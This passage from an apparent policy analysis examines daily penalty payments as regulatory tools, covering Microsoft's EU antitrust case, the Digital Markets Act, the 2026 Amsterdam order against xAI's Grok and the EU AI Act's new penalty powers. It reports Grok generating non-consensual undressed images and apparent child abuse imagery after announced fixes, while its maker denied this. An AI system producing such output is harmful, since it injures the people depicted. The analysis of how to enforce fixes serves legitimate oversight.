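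Both arguments have some merit. The consultants had noticed that Microsoft's published documentation for another of its protocols was better, so the company evidently knew how to write a usable specification. The four companies had an interest in finding fault, but their complaints largely matched those of the consultants, whom the Commission had hired. But Microsoft said it made more progress in three months with an agreed work plan than in the previous 16 without one. If that is right, the Commission could have had usable documentation sooner by agreeing on the plan in 2004. However, the daily penalty was running throughout those three months, so the progress can't be credited to the plan alone.

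The cost of writing the documents can't explain Microsoft's delay, because even at €1,000 a day each, 300 employees would have cost €300,000 a day, a fifth of the penalty. Microsoft had much more to lose from competitors using the finished documents.

An AI developer could have the same dispute with a regulator over whether a patch fixes a flaw. In the Microsoft case, the Commission relied on outside technical advisers and a monitoring trustee, Neil Barrett, whom it chose from four candidates Microsoft had proposed. This made it harder for the company to dismiss him as hostile.

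### From documentation to price

The Commission did not penalise Microsoft over the documentation again, and the dispute moved to what Microsoft charged for it. The 2004 decision allowed a reasonable price, but that price could not include the "strategic value" that the information had only because Windows was on nearly every office computer. Microsoft cut its prices in October 2005, August 2006 and May 2007. The Commission accepted the prices only after another change on 22 October 2007, which it treats as the date of compliance.

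In February 2008 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to pay €899 million in penalties for the 488 days from 21 June 2006 to 21 October 2007. The total would have been about €1.42 billion at the maximum daily rates. The Commission took into account that Microsoft's prices had been much lower since May 2007, and that its decision covered only the information Microsoft had not patented. It gave Microsoft no credit for offering to apply the May prices retroactively, because that would not undo the harm done when the old prices put companies off.

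Microsoft challenged the penalty, arguing in part that the Commission should first have specified an acceptable price. The court ruled in 2012 that the Commission did not have to, according to *Case T-167/08 Microsoft v Commission* (Kramler, 2012), a presentation by a Commission official. But the court reduced the penalty to €860 million because, according to Agence Europe's *2008 Microsoft penalty payment upheld but reduced* (2012), the Commission had allowed Microsoft to restrict the distribution of open-source products until 17 September 2007 and so could not penalize it in full for that period.

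The court upheld the original 2004 decision on that same date, and Microsoft complied on price five weeks later. It had by then held out for almost 15 months at the higher daily rate, so the judgment looks like a more immediate cause than the penalty. A company that hopes to overturn an order has a reason to wait for the ruling. Once it loses, that reason is gone, and further delay still adds to the penalty. The penalty may therefore have made Microsoft comply faster after the judgment.

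### Whether the delay paid

After the reduction, Microsoft's two penalties totaled €1.14 billion. The Commission calculated that the company had benefited from non-compliance for two years and ten months, counting from the court's refusal to suspend the order. Over that period, the penalties averaged about €1.1 million a day.

Microsoft sold about $4.6 billion of work group server software in 2005, or roughly €10 million a day, and had 74% of the market. If nearly all of that was profit, delay paid for itself if it protected at least about 11% of those sales, or eight percentage points of market share. Nobody knows how much Microsoft would have lost if competitors had been given full information at a fair price. Its share rose in 2006 and 2007, and until 22 October 2007 no direct competitor had taken a licence to build a rival system. A company with three quarters of the market could plausibly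 have lost eight points, so the delay may well have been profitable.

The case for the penalties depends more on what happened afterwards. Microsoft later posted the information on its website free of charge, and in 2011 it contributed code to Samba, free software that lets Linux servers share files with Windows computers. Kramler lists both as possible effects of the penalties, with a question mark. His caution seems right, because by 2011 the market had changed and Microsoft had other reasons to get along with Linux users.

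Microsoft and Apple made concessions in a similar order. While penalties were accruing, Microsoft worked on the documentation and Apple dropped some of its obstacles to other payment systems. Both held on much longer to the terms that earned or protected the most money, Microsoft's licence prices and Apple's commission. The penalties seem to have worked slowly on the less lucrative terms, while the companies mostly delayed changing the more lucrative ones.

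### The Digital Markets Act

The European Commission can now impose larger penalties on large platforms under the Digital Markets Act, which has applied to them since March 2024. Its periodic penalty payments can reach 5% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover. For Apple in 2025, the maximum was about €47 million a day, nearly as much as the Dutch cap allowed in total. For Meta, it was about $22 million a day, more than 200 times the Norwegian daily fine.

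On 23 April 2025 the Commission found Apple and Meta in breach. It fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could direct customers to offers outside the App Store, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between tracking and a paid subscription. Both companies had 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalties.

Apple changed its terms and fees at the end of June, when the 60 days ran out, and promised further changes later in the year. The changes applied across the EU and to far more than dating apps. The Dutch authority had needed ten weekly penalties and the threat of a second order to get a much smaller change. The size of the possible penalty may explain the difference, although Apple had also just received a fine ten times the Dutch total.

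Meta took longer. In June 2025 the Commission warned that Meta could face periodic penalties if its changes fell short. In December the Commission announced that, from January 2026, Meta would let EU users choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less data for more limited personalisation. Meta had not paid any periodic penalties under the act by then.

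Neither company's response proves that it had fixed the violation. Apple was still discussing its fees with the Commission in March 2026, nine months after it introduced new terms. Under the act, a periodic penalty runs only from a date the Commission sets in a separate decision. Until the Commission makes that decision, a company can revise its terms, wait for the Commission's assessment and revise them again without owing anything for the days in between. The Commission had set Microsoft's date in advance, so Microsoft was liable for the months the assessment took.

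## The Dutch court order against Grok

Microsoft and the European Commission argued for years over whether Microsoft's documentation was good enough. In 2026 a court in Amsterdam had to settle a similar argument about the safeguards in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI said it had stopped Grok from undressing people in photographs, but Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that fights online sexual abuse, showed that Grok could still do it seven weeks after the last announced fix. On 26 March the court banned such images and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of disobedience.

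### From the launch to the hearing

People can use Grok in its own app, on its website or through Musk's social network X. From about 29 December 2025, X users could use Grok to edit any image posted on the network, according to the published judgment in the case, Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the first 11 days, or about 190 a minute, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate covers sexualised images of all kinds, so the court's later ban would not have applied to all of them.

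The companies made their changes in stages. Around 4 January xAI strengthened its filters against sexualised images of children, and around 9 January it limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January X announced that its Grok account could no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Two days later *The Guardian* reported that it had still managed to make videos that put real women in revealing clothes and post them on X. xAI says that stricter safeguards for real people were in place worldwide by 20 January. Preliminary tests by Brazilian authorities, reported on 11 February, indicated that Grok was still producing sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026).

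Offlimits wrote to the companies on 4 February, demanding that they stop. It got no reply and applied to the court two weeks later. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that the group thought regulators were moving too slowly given the harm being done. In its announcement of the case, Offlimits (2026) called the situation "a slow-motion disaster" and asked for the €100,000 daily penalty that the court later granted.

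On 6 March, six days before the hearing, the companies' lawyers answered that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok allowed intimate images of real people without consent, or sexual images of children. At a meeting on 9 March, Offlimits replied that its own tests had shown otherwise. The lawyers asked which account and tool it had used, what it had typed, when, and with what result. Later that day Offlimits tested Grok again, and on 11 March it sent the companies examples of the output. One was a video Grok had made from a photograph of a real person, placing that person in a sexual context without checking for consent.

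xAI could fairly complain that it received these examples only a day before the hearing. A developer can't investigate a failure that nobody has described to it. But it had left the February letter unanswered, even though *The Guardian* had already found in January that the measures announced on the 14th had not put an end to such material. It also sent its categorical denial before asking Offlimits how the tests had been done.

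### The companies' defence

Offlimits brought the case in summary proceedings, a fast Dutch procedure in which a judge gives a provisional ruling based on what seems plausible. The companies said they shared Offlimits' aims, so the dispute was over whether their safeguards worked and whether a court needed to intervene.

The companies argued that the January measures made it impossible for Grok to respond to requests for sexual images of children. The judge found this hard to reconcile with their argument that nobody can technically guarantee 100% compliance. She also could not see why the measures applied to Grok on X and on its website but apparently not to the app. The video of 9 March gave her a concrete reason to doubt the safeguards for adults. According to the judgment, Offlimits made the video on the same day as the companies' denial, but the letter quoted there is dated three days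 earlier. The companies did repeat the denial at the hearing.

The companies had tried the same requests themselves and said that Grok on X refused them. The judge did not think this was enough. Image generators can respond differently to the same request, and a refusal on X does not show what the app would do. xAI may also have fixed the problem between the two tests. The judgment does not establish which explanation is right.

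For images of children, the companies admitted that they had not tested requests that mentioned a child's age, because doing so is illegal. The judge replied that they therefore could not be so sure that Grok would refuse. Her reasoning is sound, but it means a developer may need special legal permission to collect the evidence a court expects. Offlimits' evidence was also weaker here. It had submitted images of a fictional girl whom it described as about 14, and the judge did not decide whether the image she discussed was illegal. She considered it enough that users could test the limits and that doubts remained about the safeguards.

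The defendants' broadest argument was that users create the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge answered that a court can order a company to prevent something without first holding it liable. xAI controls what Grok can do, so xAI is the obvious party to stop unlawful images. She did not decide whether the company was liable for images its users had already made. This distinction lets a court use accruing penalties to pressure a developer before settling the harder question of liability.

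The companies also argued that Offlimits had not made the effort to negotiate that Dutch law requires of a group suing on behalf of others. The judge rejected this argument too, citing the unanswered letter.

### Three companies, three caps

The order binds three companies. Their obligations differ because the Dutch court does not have the same power over each of them.

| Company | What it may not do | Penalty |
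|---|---|---|
| xAI, California | Generate or distribute images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent; produce, distribute, offer, display or possess child sexual abuse images in the Netherlands | €100,000 a day, up to €10 million |
| X Corp, Texas, which runs X outside Europe | Offer Grok on X while xAI is violating the ban on undressing Dutch residents | €100,000 a day, up to €10 million |
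| X Internet Unlimited Company, Dublin, which runs X in Europe | Offer Grok on X while xAI is violating either ban | €100,000 a day, up to €10 million |

The €10 million cap applies to each company separately, because the order contains three penalty clauses, each with its own daily rate and maximum. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) gives the same interpretation. If Grok breaks the first ban and remains available on X, the three companies together owe €300,000 a day, up to €30 million. The judge's reasoning mentions a single maximum of €10 million, and The Record and other outlets reported that figure without explaining that it applied three times.

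The ban on undressing people rests on data protection law, because Grok has to process a real person's data to make the image. The ban protects people who live in the Netherlands, wherever the user is. A computer-generated child may not be a real person, so there may be no personal data to protect. The judge therefore based the second ban on the general duty of care in Dutch civil law. That ban covers only what happens in the Netherlands, and it does not affect X Corp because X Corp does not offer X there.

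The order protects only people who live in the Netherlands, so xAI could in principle let Grok go on generating undressed images of people who live elsewhere. Offlimits (2026) nevertheless describes the ruling as a worldwide ban, because Grok does not check where the people in photographs live. A photograph rarely reveals this, so xAI can reliably protect Dutch residents only by protecting everyone. Clearview could cite the same difficulty as a reason it could not find and delete French faces, but xAI has to prevent new images rather than sort through old ones, so the difficulty gives it a reason to change the product everywhere.

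All three companies must also confirm to Offlimits in writing that they have complied, and how, or face the same daily penalty. Jahangir reports that they had ten working days after a bailiff delivered the judgment, but the judgment contains no such deadline. It also contains a numbering error. Read literally, it requires X Corp to confirm that it has complied with the clause that sets xAI's penalty. A court would presumably understand what the judge meant, but a company facing a penalty of €100,000 a day has an incentive to look for such mistakes.

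### A charge per day, whatever the number of images

The daily penalty does not depend on how many images Grok produces. Suppose users ask it 1,000 times a day to undress someone who lives in the Netherlands. If xAI improves its safeguards so that they block 99% of these requests instead of 90%, Grok produces 10 such images a day instead of 100. xAI still owes €100,000 for each day, because one image is enough to violate the order.

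If the safeguards block 99.9% of requests, one image a day gets through on average, and the chance of at least one violation on any given day is 63%, assuming that each request is equally likely to succeed, independently of the others. The chance falls below 10% only when the safeguards block 99.99%. The penalty therefore gives xAI little financial reason to improve its safeguards unless it can make them nearly perfect. OSHA, by contrast, can reduce its daily charge for an employer that has fixed three of its five unguarded presses.

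xAI's point about a 100% guarantee has some force here, and Dutch courts can reduce or lift a penalty if a company finds it impossible to comply. But xAI can always comply by removing the feature. A filter that lets users edit photographs of people while catching every abuse may be impossible to build, whereas Grok could simply refuse to edit photographs of people. The order leaves that choice to the company. It pushes a developer that can't build a reliable filter towards withdrawing the feature, which also means withdrawing it from people who only want to change the background of a holiday picture. For images that can do this much damage to the people in them, that seems a reasonable price.

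xAI also owes no more for violating both bans than for violating one, or for merely failing to send the letter. Once it is in breach for undressing adults, the penalty gives it no further reason to prevent sexual images of children. Criminal law still does, of course. A separate daily amount for each ban would have avoided the problem.

There are no public figures for what the image feature earns, but if a subscriber brings in €10 a month, a penalty of €300,000 a day equals the revenue from about 900,000 subscribers. So many people are unlikely to have subscribed just to undress Dutch residents in photos, so while the penalty is running, it probably costs the companies more than the forbidden images bring in. The penalty is less likely to exceed the lost revenue if xAI can comply only by removing photo editing altogether, because that feature may attract many more customers.

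The cap weakens the order further. The rate and maximum for each company match those in the example of the AI developer that left its flaw in place, so each company reaches its limit on the hundredth day of violation. If Offlimits had the judgment delivered on the day of the ruling and the companies never complied, the penalties would have stopped accruing after 3 July 2026. The bans, including the one on offering Grok on X, would remain in force, but Offlimits would have to return to court for a new penalty.

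### Proving a violation and collecting the money

The Dutch procedure is faster than most regulators' procedures. Offlimits had an enforceable order 50 days after its first letter, and the companies had to pay it only €2,226.57 in legal costs, though its real costs were no doubt higher. The order took effect immediately, so an appeal would not by itself stop the penalty from growing. The companies can also owe money without a second decision, which the French authority had to take with Clearview. Even so, the feature had been available for 87 days by the time of the ruling, and the estimated 3 million images date from the first 11 days. A daily penalty that begins with a court order comes too late when a flaw causes harm this quickly.

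Any penalty goes to Offlimits rather than the state, which gives the group a reason to keep checking Grok and could fund that work. Regulators who return to a factory or review a company's terms have no financial stake in what they find. But Offlimits is not a neutral judge of whether the violations have stopped, because it receives money if they continue.

Offlimits would also need stronger evidence to collect penalties than it did to get the order in March, when it only had to raise reasonable doubt about the safeguards. It would probably have to show that Grok violated the order on each day for which it claimed money. The ban on undressing people applies only if they have not consented, so a test with a volunteer's photograph might not count, and a test without consent would harm the person in the picture. It is easier to check whether Offlimits received the written confirmation. Designers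 of future penalties need a better way to tell whether a flaw is still there.

Of the three companies, the Irish one is the easiest to collect from, because EU countries enforce each other's judgments. But under EU rules, Offlimits can collect such a penalty in Ireland only after a Dutch court has set the final amount. Each day's penalty also lapses after six months under Dutch law unless the claimant takes steps to preserve it. A claim for a violation in April 2026 would have lapsed in October if Offlimits had done nothing.

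### After the ruling

There appears to be no public record of an appeal, a claim for penalties or any payment. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026), a legal scholar's summary written after the ruling, mentions none of them. There also appear to be no published independent tests of whether Grok still undressed people in images after 26 March, so it is unknown whether the companies fixed the flaw.

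The silence has several possible explanations. xAI may have complied, Grok may have continued to produce such images without Offlimits being able to prove it, or the two sides may have reached a private agreement. Offlimits publicised both its lawsuit and its victory, and would have had good reason to publicise a claim for millions of euros too, so it is somewhat less likely to have made one. But the lack of a claim is not evidence that a safeguard worked. Even if Grok did improve, the order is not the only possible cause, since regulators were investigating the companies and European legislators were preparing to ban AI systems that produce such images.

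xAI has continued to argue that users are responsible. In July 2026 it sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*. It was the company's first case of this kind. If the allegation is true, Grok did produce such material at some point, though not necessarily after the safeguards of 4 January.

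Later that month Jess Asato, a British MP, asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. The title of Stanciuc (2026), *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*, refers to sexualised images of Asato herself. Her claim shows that the adequacy of the safeguards was still in dispute four months after the Dutch ruling, but it does not show that they were failing then.

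xAI also went to court against a Minnesota law that prohibits companies from letting users create realistic nude images of identifiable people. InternetUA's *Суд у США призупинив закон проти ШІ-«роздягання»* (2026) reports that the company called the law a restriction on free speech and told a federal appeals court that its image tool had strict safeguards against sexualised images of real people. The court suspended the law in early October while the case continues. xAI's description of its safeguards had hardly changed since March, when the judge in Amsterdam asked for evidence that they worked.

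## Periodic penalty payments in European AI law

When the Amsterdam court ruled on Grok in March 2026, no European law specifically prohibited AI systems that undress people. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, has since added a ban to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems and the general-purpose models behind many of them. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises large AI developers, charge some of them for each day they fail to comply.

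### From a complaint to a daily charge

Article 75c of the act contains the new power, and Articles 75a to 75c set out the steps that lead up to it. An investigation can start from a complaint, a national authority's request or the AI Office's own suspicion. The Office has up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request. In an investigation, the Office can demand documents, inspect offices in the EU, order the developer to give access to the system and explain it, and bring in outside experts.

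If the Office thinks the developer has broken the act, it sends the developer preliminary findings and describes the measures it is considering. The developer can offer commitments during the proceedings. If the Office accepts them, it makes them binding and closes the case, but can reopen it if the developer breaks them or gave misleading information. If the developer offers no acceptable commitments, the Office issues a non-compliance decision, which orders the developer to comply within a "reasonable period". The Office chooses the length of this cure period.

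Periodic penalty payments can back up almost every step. The Office can use them to make a company:

- submit to an investigation or inspection, and answer inspectors correctly and completely
- supply information that the Office has demanded in a formal decision
- take corrective action under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance
- keep its binding commitments
- obey a non-compliance decision

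The corrective actions in the 2019 regulation include bringing a product into compliance, warning its users, and withdrawing or recalling it. Since Article 75c lists them separately from non-compliance decisions, the Office may be able to order a repair and attach a daily payment without first going through the whole procedure, though no court has considered the question. The preamble to the amending regulation gives this reading some support, because it lets the Office rely on general powers that the amendment does not restrict. But it also forbids the Office to use a general power to get around the limits on a specific one, and a developer would surely argue that the Office had done so.

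The Office can choose whether to impose periodic payments, which run from a date that it sets in a decision. A developer that misses its repair deadline therefore does not automatically owe anything. The Office could avoid a gap between the deadline and the start of payments by setting the date in advance, as the Commission did with Microsoft. Article 75c does not appear to rule this out.

### The 5% ceiling

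Article 75c limits each day's payment to 5% of the "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" in the previous financial year. The sensible reading is that "average daily" applies to turnover as well as income. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion takes in €100 million on an average day, so it could owe up to €5 million a day. Read literally, the phrase would allow 5% of a whole year's turnover for each day. The same company could then owe €1.825 billion a day, which would add up to a full year's turnover after 20 days. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have meant this, since they also required the payments to be proportionate.

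The word "income" is a smaller problem. If it means profit, a developer that loses money would have a ceiling of zero. The Office would then need to use turnover, but Article 75c does not specify who chooses between the two. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a payment, so they would probably settle both questions in the first large case.

The Office can also impose one-off fines for past conduct under Article 99 of the act. The maximums for the company with a turnover of €36.5 billion are as follows.

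| Penalty | Ceiling | Maximum for this company |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic penalty payment | 5% of average daily turnover, per day | €5 million a day, or €1.825 billion over a year |
| Fine for a banned practice | 7% of annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | €2.555 billion |
| Fine for most other violations | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | €1.095 billion |
| Fine for misleading information | 1% or €7.5 million, whichever is higher | €365 million |

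At the highest daily rate, the payments take 219 days to match a 3% fine and 511 days to match a 7% fine. For large companies, these periods do not depend on turnover, because both penalties are proportional to it.

The fine and the daily payments cover different periods. Suppose a flaw earns the company €1 million a day, the Office takes a year to reach its decision, and the company then has two months for repairs. Over those 14 months, the company earns about €425 million from the delay and no daily payments apply, so only the fine can take that money back. A 3% fine is large enough, and Article 99 requires authorities to consider how long a violation lasted and what the company gained from it. But the company has to expect a fine of that size. If it expects €50 million, it will delay repairs for as long as it can.

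Article 75c does not cap the total penalty, which is an improvement on the Dutch orders against Apple and Grok. The rate does not rise automatically, but the Office could presumably set a higher one in a new decision.

The ceiling of 5% of daily turnover is likely to work better against diversified companies than against specialised AI developers. Suppose two companies each earn €100 million a day from a chatbot, and a repair would reduce that revenue by 8%. Each company gains up to €8 million a day by delaying the repair. The first sells nothing else, so its penalty can't exceed €5 million a day. The second also earns €900 million a day from advertising, so its penalty could reach €50 million a day. A specialised developer may also be growing fast. If its turnover has tripled since the previous financial year, on which the ceiling is based, the maximum penalty is less than 2% of its current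 turnover.

### Chatbots are covered, the models behind them are not

The AI Office's new powers apply to two categories of AI systems defined in Article 75(1). The first covers systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model or by another company in the same corporate group. ChatGPT is an example, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. The second covers systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions to the first category include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, courts and financial institutions.

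National authorities supervise most other systems. If a start-up builds a medical chatbot on a model rented from OpenAI, the start-up normally answers to the authority in its own country. The act lets each country choose its penalties and other enforcement measures, so whether that authority can impose daily penalties depends on national law. Data protection law left the same choice to each country, and the authorities in Norway and France have different powers as a result.

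The act has separate rules and penalties for models. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the text of the act's provision on model providers as it stood in late July 2026, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in a sentence on how to set the amount, but it does not empower the Commission to impose one. The amending regulation left the article unchanged. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for cases against model providers, also covers fines.

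So the Commission can't fine a provider for each day it violates the rules on models. A lawyer might argue that the stray reference to periodic penalty payments in Article 101 grants this power, but the Norwegian fine against Meta shows that such a penalty can fail when its legal basis is unclear.

The gap matters because the act addresses many of the most serious dangers through its rules for models. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as a model helping people carry out cyberattacks. The act places fewer obligations on chatbots as systems. Its main safety requirements for high-risk AI systems won't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and many chatbots will not count as high-risk even then. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may not violate any rule that Article 75c can enforce.

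The Commission has other ways to put pressure on a model provider. It can ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for not doing so. The Commission considers how long a violation lasted when setting the fine, so delay can still increase the fine, up to the 3% ceiling. If a provider ignored a request even after a fine, the Commission could presumably fine it again, but only after issuing new preliminary findings and giving the provider at least 21 days to respond. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

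Withdrawing a model removes the gain from delay, as do the orders that close part of an American mine. But withdrawal is drastic because it affects every customer of the model, including those who never encountered the flaw. A daily penalty payment would give the Commission an option between a fine and a withdrawal.

### The ban on undressing people, and the duty to correct

The new ban in Article 5 has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

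A company obviously may not sell a system that is meant for this. For other systems, the ban applies if three things are true:

- the system's design or capabilities make such output reasonably foreseeable
- users can reproduce the output without significant technical changes to the system
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that the provider has observed or that others have reported

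This is close to the definition of a documented flaw. Suppose a tester finds that an image generator undresses people in five of 100 attempts using ordinary requests, and sends the results to the developer. The developer blocks only the tester's exact wording, so slightly different wording still works. On its face the developer is now in violation because it has not corrected the reported misuse, and a refusal filter that worked at release does not excuse ignoring later reports.

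The ban sets no maximum failure rate and no deadline for correction. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Whether a failure rate of 5% is acceptable would therefore depend on what other developers can achieve, and a rate that is acceptable this year may be too high next year. xAI complained in Amsterdam that nobody can guarantee 100% compliance, and this standard does not require it. A single image violates the Dutch order, but under the ban the AI Office has to show that the safeguards as a whole are inadequate. This is fairer to a developer with good filters and gives it a reason to improve them even if they will never be perfect, but it also makes compliance much easier to dispute.

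After a non-compliance decision, the developer and the Office would argue over whether the repair is good enough, as happened with Microsoft's documentation. Article 75c requires the developer to describe its changes, but does not specify how the Office should test them or whether payments continue during the tests. The Office should specify both in the decision, for example by naming the set of requests that the system must refuse and the failure rate it must stay below.

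The ban doesn't cover realistic pictures of real people in underwear or bikinis if they show no intimate parts and no explicit activity, although such pictures were a large part of the complaints about Grok. It also doesn't punish accidental output by users. The preamble recognises legitimate testing for child abuse material where national law allows a defence. In those countries, this could help developers who, like xAI, say they cannot legally test their own safeguards.

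Grok would come under the AI Office on both grounds, since xAI makes the model as well as the chatbot, and X is a designated very large platform. A violation of the ban could bring a fine of up to 7% of annual turnover, in addition to the daily payments. The Dutch penalties are capped at €10 million per company.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, may cover some chatbot flaws that the AI Act does not. Its Article 76 lets the Commission impose periodic penalty payments on the largest services, with the same 5% ceiling and the same awkward wording. One-off fines can reach 6% of annual turnover.

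On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives a figure of 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months, until January 2027, to meet the extra obligations. It will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, and fundamental rights.

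Dangerous medical advice could well count as a risk to users' physical well-being. If OpenAI knew that ChatGPT regularly gave such advice and did nothing, the Commission could find that it had failed to reduce the risk, order it to act, and impose daily payments if it did not. But it is unclear how much of ChatGPT these obligations cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe them as applying to the search function, and OpenAI could argue that answers generated without a web search fall outside them.

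When both laws cover a flaw, authorities should take earlier penalties for the same conduct into account so that the total stays proportionate, according to the preamble to the AI Act's amendment. Under the same preamble, the Commission may use information it obtains under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If an audit under the Digital Services Act uncovers a flaw in ChatGPT, the AI Office may therefore have to ask OpenAI for the same evidence again.

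### Enforcement so far

The Commission's power to enforce the rules on models began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, after several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The questions concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models.

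These requests went to companies as providers of models, so the Commission cannot enforce them with daily penalty payments. If a company stalls, the Commission can fine it under Article 101. If the Office had demanded information about a chatbot in a formal decision under Article 75a, it could have charged the company for each day without an answer.

The Commission's public statements have been tougher than its actions. On 11 September a spokesman told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, which covered how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI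 Act Newsletter #115*).

By early December there was no public sign of a fine, a non-compliance decision or a periodic penalty payment under the AI Act. This is not surprising, since enforcement had begun only four months earlier and the ban on using AI to undress people in images had only just taken effect. Still, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics were already complaining in October about the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it.

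Some of the procedure for daily payments is also unfinished. On 12 October the Commission published draft rules for cases under Article 75c and planned to adopt them before the end of the year. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that they cover access to evidence and time limits. The Office normally has five years to impose a penalty. Under the draft, each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. For a continuing violation, the amending regulation starts the five years only when the violation ends, so a developer can't escape a penalty by leaving a flaw in place until the time limit passes.

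The AI Office will also need people who can check a developer's claims. Three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, pointed out in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations on model providers rest on what the providers declare about themselves. In the letter, which Uuk summarised in November, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the results of safety evaluations.

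## Daily and repeat-violation penalties in American AI laws and bills

Under the EU's AI Act, daily payments start only when the AI Office sets a date for them. Some American AI bills instead follow the Clean Air Act and count each day of a continuing violation as a new one, so a company can owe money for days when nobody in government knew of the violation. Under these bills, the definition of a violation matters more than the daily rate. In most American AI laws and bills, a violation is a missing report, a skipped test or a disobeyed order, and leaving a known flaw in place rarely counts as one.

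### Three state laws

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, as enacted in 2025, bans AI systems intentionally aimed at encouraging people to harm themselves, among other uses. Before seeking a penalty, the state's attorney general must notify the company, which then has 60 days to cure the violation. If it doesn't, a court can impose a penalty of $2,000 to $40,000 for each day the violation continues. But a chatbot that encourages self-harm because of a flaw is not intentionally aimed at doing so. An attorney general could argue that a company that knowingly leaves the flaw in place intends the result, but a court might well find that knowing about a harm is different from aiming at it.

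California's SB 53 and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* deal with catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report serious incidents. SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The amended RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

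New York's penalty therefore rises for repeat violations but not for how long a violation lasts. The act does set a daily penalty of $1,000 for operating without a current disclosure statement, which lists the developer's owners and contacts. Because legislators set a daily penalty only for that violation, a court would probably not infer one for the others. A developer that ignored its own framework for a year might have committed a single violation and owe at most $1 million. The higher maximum applies only if the attorney general can show a second violation.

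### Four federal bills

Four bills in Congress would set much higher penalties. None appears to have become law by early December 2026.

- The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers of the most powerful models to report on catastrophic risks, and the largest of them to hire an outside verifier.
- The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident.
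- The US Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), sponsored by Mark Warner, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models 21 days before their release.
- The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sponsored by Josh Hawley, would make developers take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

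| Law or bill | Penalty | What starts it | What stops it | Is an unrepaired flaw a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas act | $2,000 to $40,000 a day | A banned use that the company has not cured within 60 days of notice | The banned use ends | Only if the company intended the harm |
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | No daily count | Not applicable | Only if it breaks the developer's own framework |
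| New York RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation | No daily count, except $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | The developer files or corrects the statement | Only if it breaks the developer's own framework |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4 | Up to $1 million a day | A missing report or a breach of the developer's own framework | The developer reports, or complies again | Only if it breaks the framework |
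| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | Up to $1 million a day | Refusing the verifier access, or not answering its report | The developer gives access or answers | No |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Up to $10 million a day | Disobeying an emergency order | The developer obeys, or the order ends | Only if the order makes use depend on a repair |
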